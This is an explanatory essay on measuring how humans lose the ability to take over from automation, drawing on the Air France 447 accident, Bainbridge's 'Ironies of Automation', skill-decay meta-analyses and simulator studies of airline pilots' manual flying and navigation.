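# Measuring the loss of human fallback capacity under automation

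## What fallback capacity is and why it is hard to see

Fallback capacity is the ability of the people available to do a stated task to a stated standard, in the time allowed, when the automation that normally does it is unavailable. Engineers and psychologists have worried about losing it since at least the early 1980s, first in process plants and cockpits, later in hospitals, and now in offices where AI systems write software and review documents. They worry that when a machine does the routine work, the people who back it up lose the practice they need, and that nobody notices until those people have to take over.

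Air France flight 447 is one such case. On 1 June 2009 the Airbus A330 was cruising on autopilot at about 35,000 feet between Rio de Janeiro and Paris while the captain took his rest break. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control, most likely because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The copilot at the controls pulled the nose up. In less than a minute the aircraft had left its flight envelope, the range of speeds and attitudes in which it can fly safely, according to the final report of the BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau. The left-hand display showed a false speed for only 29 seconds. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. The recordings stop at 2:14:28, and all 228 people on board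 died.

On paper, this crew was qualified for the flight. Both copilots held the required licences and ratings, and they had 6,547 and 2,936 flying hours, but in the previous three months they had made only six and seven landings. Both had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed in the 2008–2009 training season, but neither had trained at high altitude in that procedure or in manual flying. The BEA concluded that airlines and regulators had assumed any crew would first control the flight path and then quickly diagnose the fault. The accident does not prove that the pilots' skill had decayed, because nobody had an earlier measurement of their manual flying at altitude to compare with. The investigators also blamed surprise, the lack of a clear display of the speed discrepancy, and possible confusion over the stall warning, which was designed to stop when measured speeds dropped below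 60 knots.

The case shows why the definition has to specify a task, a standard, a time limit and conditions. The task was to hold pitch and thrust by hand and run the procedure for unreliable airspeed. The standard was to stay inside the flight envelope. The pilots had less than a minute, and the Flight Safety Foundation reported that each second of delay called for a firmer correction. The conditions were cruise altitude, cloud, some turbulence, a control mode with fewer automatic protections, and no captain. The same two pilots might well have coped at low altitude in a simulator. The statement "The crew can fly the aircraft by hand" doesn't specify any of these details, so nobody can test it.

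### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how such a gap opens. It deals mainly with process plants, where operators in a control room keep an industrial process on target. Bainbridge begins with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and so automates every task he can specify. The operator keeps the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and must also watch the automatic system and take over, or call someone more experienced, when it goes wrong.

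Taking over from automation requires skill. Experienced operators move a plant to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while novices overshoot and leave it swinging around the target. This manual skill deteriorates without use, especially the judgement of how much to adjust and when. A veteran who has spent years monitoring may therefore have become a novice again, and will struggle to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from his own clumsy correction. Knowledge also fades without use, and the understanding that lets an operator improvise develops only through acting and seeing the result. These losses matter most because operators have to take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than average.

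Even a fully skilled operator who has to take over at once lacks an up-to-date picture of what the process is doing. To build that picture, operators who ran plants by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over.

Monitoring is no easier. Vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Alarms can detect problems, but somebody still has to notice when an alarm fails. Having operators keep a written log helps little, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in. Operators also cannot fully check the computer's decisions in real time, because the company installed it to decide faster than a person and weigh more factors. They can at best judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

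Bainbridge drew two conclusions that bear on measurement. An automated plant's first operators bring skills they learned by doing the work by hand, so the early years can look fine, but later generations of operators will not have those skills. More reliable systems also leave operators less practice, so the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training.

She also limited the problem to processes that must keep running, such as an aircraft in flight, and that leave a person just enough time to act when something fails. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the plant can do so automatically, and if a failure runs its course within seconds, only an automatic response is fast enough.

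The evidence in Bainbridge's paper is uneven. For manual skill, it cites comparisons between experienced and inexperienced operators, not between the same operators before and after automation, and it gives no rate of loss. The claim about monitoring had firmer support. Strauch recounts in *Ironies of Automation*, a 2017 tribute that reuses Bainbridge's title, that Wickens and Kessel had found that people who controlled a system by hand detected its failures better than people who monitored an automated one. By Strauch's count, some 1,800 scholarly works had cited Bainbridge by late 2016, and he considered the problems still unresolved. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend the argument to AI agents, programs that work through many steps with little human direction. People who approve an agent's steps all day stop paying close attention to what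 they approve, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that they also lose the critical habits that checking requires. Their position paper draws on studies of other tasks and developers' own accounts, and does not itself measure a decline in overseers.

### The parts of the capacity

Skill is the part of fallback capacity that practice maintains. *The Institutional Window* (2026), an economic model of firms that use AI, defines it as a worker's probability-weighted capacity to recover a case when the AI fails. But a skilled person also needs to know what is happening now, and needs working tools, the authority to use them, enough equally able colleagues to handle the load, and time. On flight 447, the control surfaces followed the pilots' inputs, the engines ran normally, and two qualified pilots sat at the controls, but these did not compensate for what was missing. Authority cannot make up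 for not knowing what to do, but time can make up for some of the other gaps, since an operator with half an hour can work out what the plant is doing.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) gives an overlapping list of four requirements for people who supervise AI systems: causal power, epistemic access (roughly, the ability to know what they need to know), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Oversight is effective only when all four are present. The requirement about intentions is a useful addition because a reviewer who is able and informed but will not make the effort prevents nothing, and a skill test will not identify such a reviewer.

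It is easy to miscount qualified people. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, give the example of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Between 2024 and 2025, its submissions rose by 59.8 percent and its number of reviewers more than doubled. The number of area chairs, who reconcile conflicting reviews and help to reach decisions, grew by only 31.9 percent, so each chair's load rose from 11.6 submissions to 14.1. A total count of everyone involved in checking would have looked healthy. Gan and Gan conclude that a measure of capacity should refer to one specified task.

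Designers can set the time part in advance. A nuclear industry standard, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), lists the minimum intervals that a plant's design must provide before its safety analysis may count on an operator's action. It sets no requirements for staffing or qualification, so a plant can meet the standard without showing that the operators on a given shift could act in the time provided.

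*Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) divides skill into execution, oversight, exploration and framing, and points out that these need not change together. Someone who hands work to an AI may get less practice in doing it and more in supervising it. This is a fair objection to talk of decline in general. A programmer may be getting worse at writing code and better at judging it, and we can tell which ability matters without the tool only if we specify the task.

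### Four kinds of failure that look alike

People can perform badly without their machine, or alongside it, for quite different reasons. Skill decay is the loss of a skill through lack of practice, and deskilling is skill decay caused by handing the task to a machine. Bainbridge's veteran operator, who now makes the plant oscillate, is an example.

Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because a machine did the task during training. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* warns that trainee sonographers who learn anatomy and measurement only with AI assistance may never become able to recognise when the AI is wrong. It adds that there is no direct evidence of deskilling in sonographers. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol with introducing together the concepts of deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling, in which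 people learn bad habits from an AI's mistakes. A before-and-after comparison misses never-skilling because the trainee's score was never high and so does not fall. Measuring it requires a fixed standard or a comparable group that trained without the aid. Cottingham (2026), in *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education*, found many warnings about these risks but few data, and reports that often seem to contradict each other.

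In the out-of-the-loop problem, a person's skill may be intact, but they take over slowly or badly because they have not been following the situation. The captain of flight 447 had missed the previous ninety seconds when he returned to the cockpit, and more practice at the controls would not have told him what had happened. The remedy is time to catch up, or a display that brings a newcomer up to date quickly.

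People show automation bias when they follow an automated aid's wrong advice or miss what it fails to flag. Clinicians, for instance, have dropped correct first judgements after an AI advised them wrongly. This is not strictly a loss of fallback capacity, since the aid is still running, but it matters because a person who defers to a failing aid will be late to realise that they need to take over.

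### A level that rises and falls

The skill and staffing behind a human fallback can be treated as what engineers call a state variable, a quantity that describes a system's condition at a given moment and, together with what is added and lost, determines its own next value. The water level in a reservoir is one example. Practice, training and hiring add to fallback capacity, while forgetting and departures reduce it. Gan and Gan describe future capacity as the part of present capacity that survives plus the practice and training that have newly taken effect. Other recent work, including *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) and *The enrichment paradox* (2026), expresses similar accounts as equations.

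In a hypothetical department, twenty people can do a job by hand. Each year two of them retire and two newcomers reach the standard, so the number stays at twenty. Then a machine takes over the routine cases, and newcomers get too little practice to reach the standard. After one year eighteen people can do the job unaided, and after five years ten, even if none of the veterans forgets anything. The loss is hard to see because the department still employs twenty people and nothing has gone wrong in the meantime.

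Switching off an automated system does not restore the human skills lost while it was in use. *AI Debris* (2026), which examines what failed AI systems leave behind, observes that organisations often expect their old capabilities to return once they remove a system, but skilled staff and tacit knowledge may have gone. Simulators and designed exercises can replace routine work as a source of these skills, as Gan and Gan allow, provided that someone checks what people learn from them.

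Everyday performance does not reveal fallback capacity, because a score achieved with an aid measures the person and the machine together, and a good aid makes up for whatever skill the person has lost. Bainbridge saw the same effect in plant equipment, where automatic control can hide a developing fault by correcting for it until the fault is beyond control. Gan and Gan simulate an organisation whose staff check work for errors with the help of an automated checker. With the weakest checker, the organisation catches 86.8 percent of errors while the checker works and 75.0 percent when it first fails. With the strongest, it catches 99.3 percent and then 21.5 percent, because the better tool makes human skill less valuable day to day and the organisation stops routine practice. These figures come from a model with chosen parameters and are not measured failure rates, but they show that aided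 scores can rank two organisations' fallback capacity in the wrong order.

Accident counts have a similar defect, because they can fall while people get worse at recovering from failures. Suppose that a system fails a thousand times a year and operators recover 99 percent of the failures, which leaves ten accidents. Engineers then improve the system until it fails only a hundred times a year, but the operators, now short of practice, recover only 95 percent. Accidents drop to five, while the chance that operators fail to recover a given failure rises from 1 percent to 5 percent. This is a good trade if only total harm matters. It looks worse if the remaining failures are the severe ones, or if they all arrive on the same day. The accident count cannot distinguish these situations. It is even less useful for measuring a slow loss that involves no single disaster. An example is gradual disempowerment,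 the feared loss of human influence over society's main systems as AI takes over the work that kept those systems dependent on people.

The direct way to measure fallback capacity is a withdrawal test, a planned test in which the tester removes the aid and scores how well people do the task without it. The score covers the skill part of fallback capacity but largely leaves out staffing, authority and surprise. Ordinary inspection is a poor substitute. French authorities carried out about 80 inspections a year at Air France, which flew some 350,000 flights, and the BEA noted that crews under inspection know what the inspector expects and generally manage to show it. At the time of the accident, the authority's in-flight inspections had led to no specific comments to the airline. But an internal Air France safety report, written after a number of incidents and accidents, described the piloting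 abilities of some long-haul pilots as poor.

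## Retention experiments: how fast unused skills decay

In a retention experiment, researchers train people to a known level, keep them from practising for weeks or months, and then retest them on the same task. They therefore have a baseline score for each person, which nobody had for the pilots of flight 447.

In an influential retention experiment published in 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained two groups in an aircraft simulator, gave one group twice as much training as the other, and retested both after four months without practice. Both groups had forgotten enough of their procedures, the fixed sequences of separate actions, to matter in practice. Their control of the flight path had declined on only some measures, and never by enough to matter operationally. The Flight Safety Foundation groups procedural skills with other cognitive skills, such as keeping track of completed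 steps, picturing the aircraft's position and doing mental calculations. It adds that regulators used the study to guide their rules on how recently a pilot must have flown.

### What the pooled studies found

A single experiment with one retention interval cannot give a rate of decay. In *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998) pooled 178 results covering 8,719 people, after removing 11 outliers. For each result, they subtracted the average score at the end of training from the average score at the retest, then divided the difference by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. A value of −1 means the average score fell by one standard deviation.

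| Time without practice | Average change (standard deviations) | Results | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | about 0 | 3 | 45 |
| 1–7 days | −1.01 | 89 | 3,325 |
| 8–14 days | −1.52 | 13 | 680 |
| 15–28 days | −0.93 | 19 | 766 |
| 29–90 days | −0.65 | 33 | 2,656 |
| 91–180 days | −1.39 | 7 | 302 |
| 181–365 days | −1.03 | 11 | 670 |
| More than 365 days | −1.27 | 3 | 275 |

Arthur and colleagues concluded that longer gaps bring larger losses, but the losses in the table do not grow steadily. People lost more after two weeks than after most of a year, probably because each row pools different tasks, so the rows differ in task as well as interval. Half of the results come from gaps of a week or less, and only three come from gaps of more than a year. Laboratories produced 88 percent of the original data. The researchers had hoped to fit a decay curve but gave up because the data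 were too unevenly distributed.

The effect sizes are also easy to misread. Arthur and colleagues put the loss after more than a year at 1.4 standard deviations in their summary, slightly above the 1.27 in their table. If scores follow a bell curve, a fall of 1.4 standard deviations puts the average returner below about 92 percent of people who have just finished training. They wrongly describe it as performing at less than 92 percent of the earlier level, which suggests a much smaller drop.

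Across all intervals, people lost 0.75 standard deviations on physical tasks and 1.15 on cognitive ones. The loss was 0.32 when researchers scored speed and 1.00 when they scored accuracy, so someone may come back nearly as fast as before but make more mistakes. The average loss was 2.07 when the retest conditions differed from those in training and 0.94 when they were similar. This comparison may matter most for fallback capacity, because real equipment failures seldom resemble the training room, but the 2.07 figure comes from only four results.

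Arthur and colleagues found that people lost more skill on continuous tasks, such as tracking a moving target, than on fixed sequences, such as preflight checks (losses of 1.04 and 0.71). This was the reverse of what they expected, and it seems to contradict the 1971 experiment. However, their continuous category also included problem solving, and 85 of its results came from cognitive tasks, compared with 24 for fixed sequences. They suspected that this imbalance had caused the reversal, but had too few results in each combination to check.

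*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) analyzes 1,344 results from 457 reports on skills that involve movement. It estimates that unused skills decline by 0.08 standard deviations a month in accuracy and 0.06 in speed. It also reports the loss as a share of what people gained in training, which is more useful for planning. Without use, people lost half of their gain in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half of their gain in speed after about 13. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, which pools 111 results, finds an average loss of only 0.38 standard deviations and no clear linear relationship with the length of the gap. The average depends a good deal on which tasks and studies are included.

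Retests can hide decay. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, the dissertation behind the larger analysis, warns that researchers need to separate what people have retained from what they relearn during the test. If someone fumbles the first attempt and recovers by the fifth, the average of the five overstates how much they retained, and in an emergency they may get only one attempt. Averages can also hide how many people still meet a standard. Tatel cites a study in which only 5 percent of medical students passed a test of first aid and basic life support two years after qualifying.

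Experience probably slows skill loss, though the evidence is thin. *Competence retention in safety-critical professions* (Vlasblom et al., 2020) reviews research on jobs where errors endanger people. It reports that novices who did not practise after initial training lost skill faster than novices who did, and faster than groups with mixed or little experience. Vlasblom and colleagues call for more research on how often people need refresher training, and in particular on complex skills outside medicine.

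### Six months away from a simulated airliner

Wijlens, Zaal and Pool (2020), in *Retention of Manual Control Skills in Multi-Axis Tracking Tasks*, looked more closely at manual control, the skill that had held up well in 1971. Their experiment, a collaboration between Delft University of Technology and NASA's Ames Research Center, used 38 people who had never done the task, nearly all of them students. The researchers chose novices because they could not expect practising pilots to stop flying for months.

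Each participant used a sidestick to keep a simulated aircraft aligned with a moving target in roll and pitch. The aircraft behaved like a medium-sized airliner close to a stall at 41,000 feet, where it drifts away from a steady attitude unless the pilot corrects it. Everyone trained for 100 runs of 90 seconds, spread over four days. The researchers then divided the participants into three groups of similar ability. One group returned only after six months, another after three and six months, and the third after two, four and six months.

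The score was the root mean square error, an average distance from the target that gives extra weight to large misses. Two people can reach the same score in different ways, so the researchers also modelled the person as part of a control loop. The person sees an error and moves the stick, the aircraft responds, and the error changes. The model divides the stick movement into a regular response to the error in that axis, interference from the other axis, and a remainder it cannot predict. To separate these parts, the researchers built each target motion from ten sine waves and used different frequencies for roll and pitch, so they could trace a stick movement to its cause.

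By the end of training, the average error had fallen to about 1.3 degrees in pitch and 1.8 in roll. At each group's first retest, it was on average 0.19 degrees higher in pitch and 0.58 higher in roll, even though participants were moving the stick more than they had at the end of training. They had lost only about 5 percent of the improvement they had made during training in pitch and 13 percent in roll. The researchers suggest that pitch held up better because participants mastered it earlier and kept practising it for the remaining runs, which is known as overlearning.

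Wijlens and colleagues had predicted that the skill would hold at first and then decay faster and faster. But the groups that first returned after two, three and six months showed no significant difference in error, which suggested a quick early loss that then levels off. This is reasonable but weak evidence for a curve, because with 12 or 13 people in a group, a real difference between two months and six could easily go undetected, and nobody measured the skill in the first seven weeks, when most of the loss would have occurred. In the master's thesis on the same experiment, *Objective Evaluation of the Retention of Manual Control Skills*, Wijlens (2019) says that an accurate curve would need more people and gaps ranging from hours to several years.

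The evidence on relearning is more encouraging. The researchers fitted this curve to the errors in training and again at the six-month test:

error after run i = final error + (1 − F)^i × (starting error − final error)

F is the share of the remaining gap that each run closes. For the group that had not touched the simulator for six months, F in pitch was 0.065 in training and 0.226 at the retest. At those rates, closing half of the gap takes about ten runs in training and about three at the retest. F also rose in roll for this group, and in both axes for the group tested at three and six months. F fell in the third group, but those participants had lost too little skill for a relearning rate to mean much, and the fit in pitch produced an impossible negative final error.

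Five runs, which took less than eight minutes at the controls, restored performance after two months but not after three. At the six-month test, one participant was still considerably worse after 25 runs, while a few others did better than at the end of their training. An operator who has half an hour to practise before taking over may therefore perform much better than one who has a minute, even if both have lost the same amount of skill.

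### Airline pilots who had stopped flying

The evidence on experienced professionals is less controlled. *Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), a Honeywell study funded by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), compared 24 pilots qualified on the Airbus A320 or the Boeing 737. Eight met the FAA's requirement for recent flying experience, eight had last flown one of these aircraft 6 to 12 months earlier, and eight had last flown one 12 to 24 months earlier. Each group had four pilots per aircraft type.

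The pilots flew a simulated trip from Phoenix to Los Angeles, divided into seven scenarios. They reviewed the flight plan, set up the cockpit, departed, traded speed against climb at high altitude, responded to changes from air traffic control, managed the descent, and switched navigation sources for the approach. The researchers used recordings, simulator data and the pilots' spoken reasoning to judge which skills each pilot was using.

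Knowledge of the automation seemed to decline most, especially knowledge of how the flight management computer interacts with the autopilot and automatic thrust. Some pilots also seemed to have forgotten company procedures or where to find information on the displays. Pilots retained their knowledge of standard flight profiles and local knowledge such as the terrain around Phoenix. The cognitive skills of collecting information, combining it and making estimates seemed more vulnerable than predicting, planning and communicating. Pilots who had been away for more than a year used the vulnerable skills slightly less often.

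The study can suggest what to investigate, but it cannot establish how much skill pilots lose. Nobody had tested the absent pilots before they stopped flying, so they may have differed from the current pilots all along. Half of the 24 had trouble programming and checking a hold, the racetrack pattern that an aircraft flies while it waits for clearance, but their trouble was unrelated to how long they had been away. Results from groups this small also vary widely by chance. If every pilot had the same 50 percent risk of failing a task, a group of eight would have from two to six failures 93 percent of the time. A conventional significance test would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two groups of eight only if the true difference were at least about 1.5 standard deviations, which is more than the average loss that Arthur and colleagues found after a year.

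Eleven of the absent pilots came back for a second session five months later, which allowed some comparison of the same pilots over time. But eleven people split between two aircraft types and two lengths of absence are not enough to estimate a decay rate either. Lubold and colleagues also noticed that pilots were sometimes wrong about what they had done, so asking pilots whether they feel rusty is a poor substitute for testing them.

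### Two curves through the same points

Suppose a trainee gains 100 points of skill and, as in the 2025 analysis of accuracy, has lost half of them after 6.5 months without practice. How much is left after two years depends on the shape of the decay curve, and two common curves give very different estimates.

In exponential decay, a person loses the same share of what remains every month:

S(t) = S₀ × q^t

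Here S₀ is the skill at the end of training, t is the number of months without practice, and q is the survival rate, the share of skill that remains after one such month. An organisation's survival rate also has to allow for people who leave. Half the skill remains after 6.5 months if q is 0.5^(1/6.5), or about 0.90. The trainee loses about 10 percent of the remaining skill each month and after 24 months has 100 × 0.90^24, or about 8 points.

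In power-law decay, the share lost each month shrinks as time passes:

S(t) = S₀ × (1 + t)^(−b)

The exponent b sets how steep the curve is. If half of the skill remains after 6.5 months, then 7.5^(−b) equals 0.5 and b is about 0.344. The trainee loses 21 percent of the skill in the first month but only about 2.5 percent of what remains in the thirteenth. After 24 months, the trainee has about 33 points left (100 × 25^(−0.344)).

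| Months without practice | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 79 |
| 6.5 | 50 | 50 |
| 12 | 28 | 41 |
| 24 | 8 | 33 |

If a researcher tests a trainee at the end of training and again at 6.5 months, and the scores are 100 and 50, both curves fit perfectly. Once the starting level is known, each formula has only one adjustable number, so a single retest determines that number and leaves no data to check the curve's shape. A straight line would fit too, and it would reach zero at 13 months. A third test, preferably very early or very late, could separate the curves if the measurements were precise enough. The levelling-off in the Delft data fits both formulas, because both drop quickly at first and then flatten.

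Adding test dates is a problem because every test gives the participant some practice. Researchers can avoid this by testing a separate group at each date, as the Delft team did for the first retests, but this requires many more people. A group average can also have a different shape from any individual's curve. Suppose one person loses 30 percent of their remaining skill each month and another loses 2 percent. Both skills decay exponentially, but their average falls by 16 percent in the first month and by only about 2 percent a month after a year, much like a power law. A manager who applied the average curve to the first person would badly overestimate what that person could still do.

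### Disuse is different from supervision

People in these experiments stop doing the task altogether, whereas someone who supervises a machine still comes to work, reads the instruments, talks to colleagues and sometimes does part of the task by hand. *Procedural skill retention and decay* identifies occasional chances to perform as a possible influence on the rate of decay, and the Delft participants needed only a few minutes to recover their skill after two months. Decay rates measured under complete disuse may therefore overstate how fast a supervisor loses skill.

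Retention experiments may also point to the wrong skills. The absent pilots in the Honeywell study seemed to lose their knowledge of the automation first, but a pilot who works with the autopilot every day keeps using that knowledge and gets less practice at flying by hand and working out the aircraft's position without the computer. Supervision can also last for decades, far longer than any interval in these experiments. A supervisor counts as a current practitioner throughout, whereas everyone knows that a pilot returning after a year away is out of practice. To find out what supervision does to skill, researchers have to test people who are still doing the job, as Casner and colleagues did with working airline pilots in a simulator.

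## Simulator tests of working airline pilots

An airliner's automation comes in layers, and a simulator lets researchers remove them one at a time. The autopilot moves the controls and the autothrottle sets the thrust. The flight director calculates how to steer and shows the result as a moving cue, which a pilot can follow by hand. The flight management computer stores the route, tracks the aircraft's position and switches to each waypoint in turn. An alerting system monitors the instruments for faults. Pilots who turn off both the autopilot and the flight director fly on "raw data", reading attitude, speed, height and course from the instruments and working out the control movements themselves. They get little practice at this because crews fly most approaches with the flight director on (Behrend and Lafargue, 2019).

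In a typical test, an active pilot flies an arrival or an approach with some of these layers missing, and researchers measure how far the aircraft strays from its assigned course, height and speed.

### Sixteen Boeing 747 pilots

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 paid volunteers from US airlines in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged 17,844 flying hours. Each flew with a copilot who was working with the researchers. The copilot carried out routine requests but gave no advice and did not point out anything unusual.

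The researchers first tested hand-flying during an arrival, an approach and a missed approach, the climb after a landing is abandoned. They counted a deviation when a pilot strayed by more than 10 knots or 300 feet, or when the course needle reached the end of its scale. The pilots deviated on 19 of 336 assignments (about 6 percent) with the flight director on and 34 of 336 (about 10 percent) on raw data. Most of the extra deviations were in speed during the missed approach, where pilots missed 12 of 32 speed assignments on raw data and 2 of 32 with the flight director. (These figures come from the paper's table; a sentence in its text reverses the two conditions.) Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with all the aids off, so Casner and colleagues concluded that hand-flying skill had remained mostly intact without regular practice.

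Next, the pilots had to navigate without the flight management computer, using radio beacons. A pilot navigating this way tunes a receiver, sets a course, keeps track of the aircraft's position and resets the equipment at each waypoint. All 16 had learned the method in their early training, and none still practised it. They could work the equipment. Fifteen tuned the first beacon correctly, and 15 reached it. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Four pilots missed a total of five descents, by an average of 4,686 feet, after reading them from the chart and saying them aloud. Four did not set the final approach course. Seven misplaced the missed-approach point, where a pilot who cannot see the runway must climb away. Three went below the lowest permitted height, and six flew the wrong heading afterwards. Only one pilot made no navigation errors.

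That last result overstates the contrast with hand-flying. Each pilot had ten chances to make a navigation error, and together they made 27 errors in 160 chances, or 17 percent. The raw-data test gave each pilot 21 chances to deviate. If the risk had been 10 percent each time, independent of earlier mistakes, only about one pilot in nine would have finished that test without a deviation. Some navigation errors also had a common cause, since the four pilots who did not set the approach course were among the seven who misplaced the missed-approach point.

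The severity of the errors is better evidence of a difference between the two kinds of skill. The few pilots who left the approach path while hand-flying noticed quickly and broke off the approach, whereas some who lost their place in the procedure missed a descent by thousands of feet. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture of the flight is "flat-out intellectual work". But the pilots had also practised hand-flying more. Eleven of the 16 at least sometimes flew by hand with the flight director on, while none navigated by beacons. The results alone cannot show whether cognitive skills fade faster or these pilots had practised them less, though the 1971 retention experiment found a similar pattern after equal disuse.

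### Faults without an alarm

Casner and colleagues also secretly disabled the alerting system and introduced three instrument faults. The table shows how many of the 16 pilots responded in each way.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Cross-checked other instruments | Consequence | Diagnosed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's altimeter lagged | 16 | 11 | 12 left their assigned altitude | 13 |
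| Pilot's heading indicator was wrong | 15 | 10 | 6 left their assigned heading | 9 |
| All airspeed readings were wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning | 15 |

Nearly every pilot noticed each problem, but many failed to deal with it in time. All five pilots who did not cross-check the altimeter left their altitude, but so did seven of the 11 who cross-checked it.

For the airspeed fault, the researchers simulated a blockage in the system that measures air pressure, a failure similar to the one that probably began the emergency on flight 447. Fourteen pilots lowered the nose when the stall warning first shook the control column, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots had two warnings or fewer, and the other half had between four and 13. Pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better on any of the three faults. Casner and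 colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures.

The pilots had good reason to expect an alert if an instrument failed. Some of their poor performance may therefore reflect automation bias (here, relying on an aid that did not flag a fault) rather than a loss of diagnostic skill.

### What the pilots were thinking about

About every two minutes, except during the instrument faults, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally, such as what to do next, or something unrelated. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20 percent of the time with full automation, 12 percent when they steered by the flight director, and 7 percent on raw data. In the navigation test, the share fell from 20 percent with the flight management computer to 5 percent without it.

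Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings during the airspeed fault (0.76). The first correlation means that mind-wandering can account for about 30 percent of the variation in navigation errors between pilots. Hand-flying showed no such relationship.

Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep rehearsing navigation if they follow the computer's work, but lose the skill if their minds wander. If they are right, two people with the same supervisory job could keep very different amounts of skill, and the difference would not show in a record of their hours.

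The correlations are weak evidence for this. With only 16 pilots, the 95 percent confidence interval for the first correlation runs from about 0.09 to 0.83. Also, a distractible pilot might daydream more and make more mistakes without having lost any skill. To test the explanation, researchers would need to have some pilots monitor more actively for a long period and then compare them with the rest. Casner and colleagues call for such research but question whether people can monitor better at all when the automation seldom fails.

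### Recent practice and total experience

Casner and colleagues did not compare their pilots with a better-practised group. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, compared 126 randomly selected airline pilots, grouped as captains or first officers on short-haul or long-haul fleets. Each pilot flew a raw-data approach using the instrument landing system, which guides an aircraft to the runway with two radio beams. The localiser marks the runway's centreline, and the glide slope marks the angle of descent. Long-haul pilots flew less accurately than short-haul pilots, and a pilot's fleet predicted accuracy better than any other variable. Recent flying was a significantly better predictor than time since flight school or total experience.

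The earlier *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) gives more detail on the two groups that differ most. It tested 27 long-haul captains on the Airbus A340 and 30 short-haul first officers on the smaller A320. The captains averaged about 15,000 flying hours and the first officers about 3,400, but the captains had made only 3.4 landings in the previous 30 days, compared with 16.6 for the first officers. Because skilled pilots may be more likely to volunteer, the researchers selected pilots at random and the airline assigned them to take part as part of their duties. Two volunteers replaced captains who reported sick.

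The pilots flew in the early hours of the morning, had to abandon one approach, and then lost the autopilot and flight director before the next. Licensing rules allowed them to stray by one dot on the localiser and glide slope displays. Seven of the 27 captains exceeded a limit, compared with two of the 30 first officers. With so few failures, this difference is not conclusive (an exact test gives a p-value of about 0.07). The difference in accuracy was much clearer, with the captains' root mean square error about 2.5 times the first officers' on the localiser and 2.3 times on the glide slope.

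The captains were also 20 years older on average, and their aircraft was more than four times as heavy. The captains' last two simulator sessions had emphasised operational decisions, while the first officers' had reportedly included manual flying. Haslbeck and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to everyday practice, but this comparison cannot separate practice from training, age or aircraft type. The larger study could at least separate rank from fleet, because it included long-haul first officers and short-haul captains.

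Even a perfect comparison of fleets would not isolate the effect of automation, because long-haul pilots would make few landings even if they had no autopilot. A 1995 study by Veillette, which Haslbeck and colleagues summarise, provides more direct evidence. Veillette compared pilots accustomed to different degrees of automation, and those used to more of it strayed significantly further from the ideal flight path.

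Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, looked for the effect of practice within a single fleet. Sixty-six Boeing 737 pilots at a British low-fare airline flew a raw-data approach with one engine shut down and a changing crosswind, followed by a missed approach. An examiner rated the flying of 78 percent as desirable and that of 22 percent as tolerable, meaning not necessarily dangerous but not a standard for other pilots to follow. All the pilots had passed their annual licence check just before the exercise. A second examiner independently rated 16 of the flights and disagreed with the first about only one.

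Pilots who had flown more manual approaches in the previous month kept a steadier airspeed while following the beams (a correlation of −0.44 between the number of approaches and the variation in speed). Total flying hours were not significantly related to any measure of performance. Hours on older, less automated aircraft were related to how pilots moved the controls, but not to how accurately the aircraft flew. Ebbatson concluded that even a long career of manual flying does not protect a pilot who has had little recent practice.

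The statistical support for this conclusion is moderate. Ebbatson recorded 74 measures of performance, so three or four would probably have shown a significant relationship with recent practice by chance. Twelve did, and in all of them, pilots with more practice had smaller errors or used gentler control movements. But pilots partly choose how much they practise. Some told Ebbatson that they were in a "catch 22", because switching off the automation risked an error, while leaving it on let their skills decay. Confident and capable pilots may be more willing to switch the automation off, in which case skill would also lead to practice.

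### Confidence and performance

*Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) tested 30 US airline pilots, without briefing them first, on five raw-data manoeuvres: a takeoff, an engine failure during takeoff, a holding pattern, an instrument landing system approach and a missed approach. A check pilot graded each manoeuvre on a five-point scale, where 4 was the standard for an airline transport pilot licence, 3 meant minor deviations that the pilot promptly corrected, and 2 meant major deviations lasting more than ten seconds. The average grade was below 4 for every manoeuvre, ranging from 3.2 for takeoff to less than 2.4 for holding.

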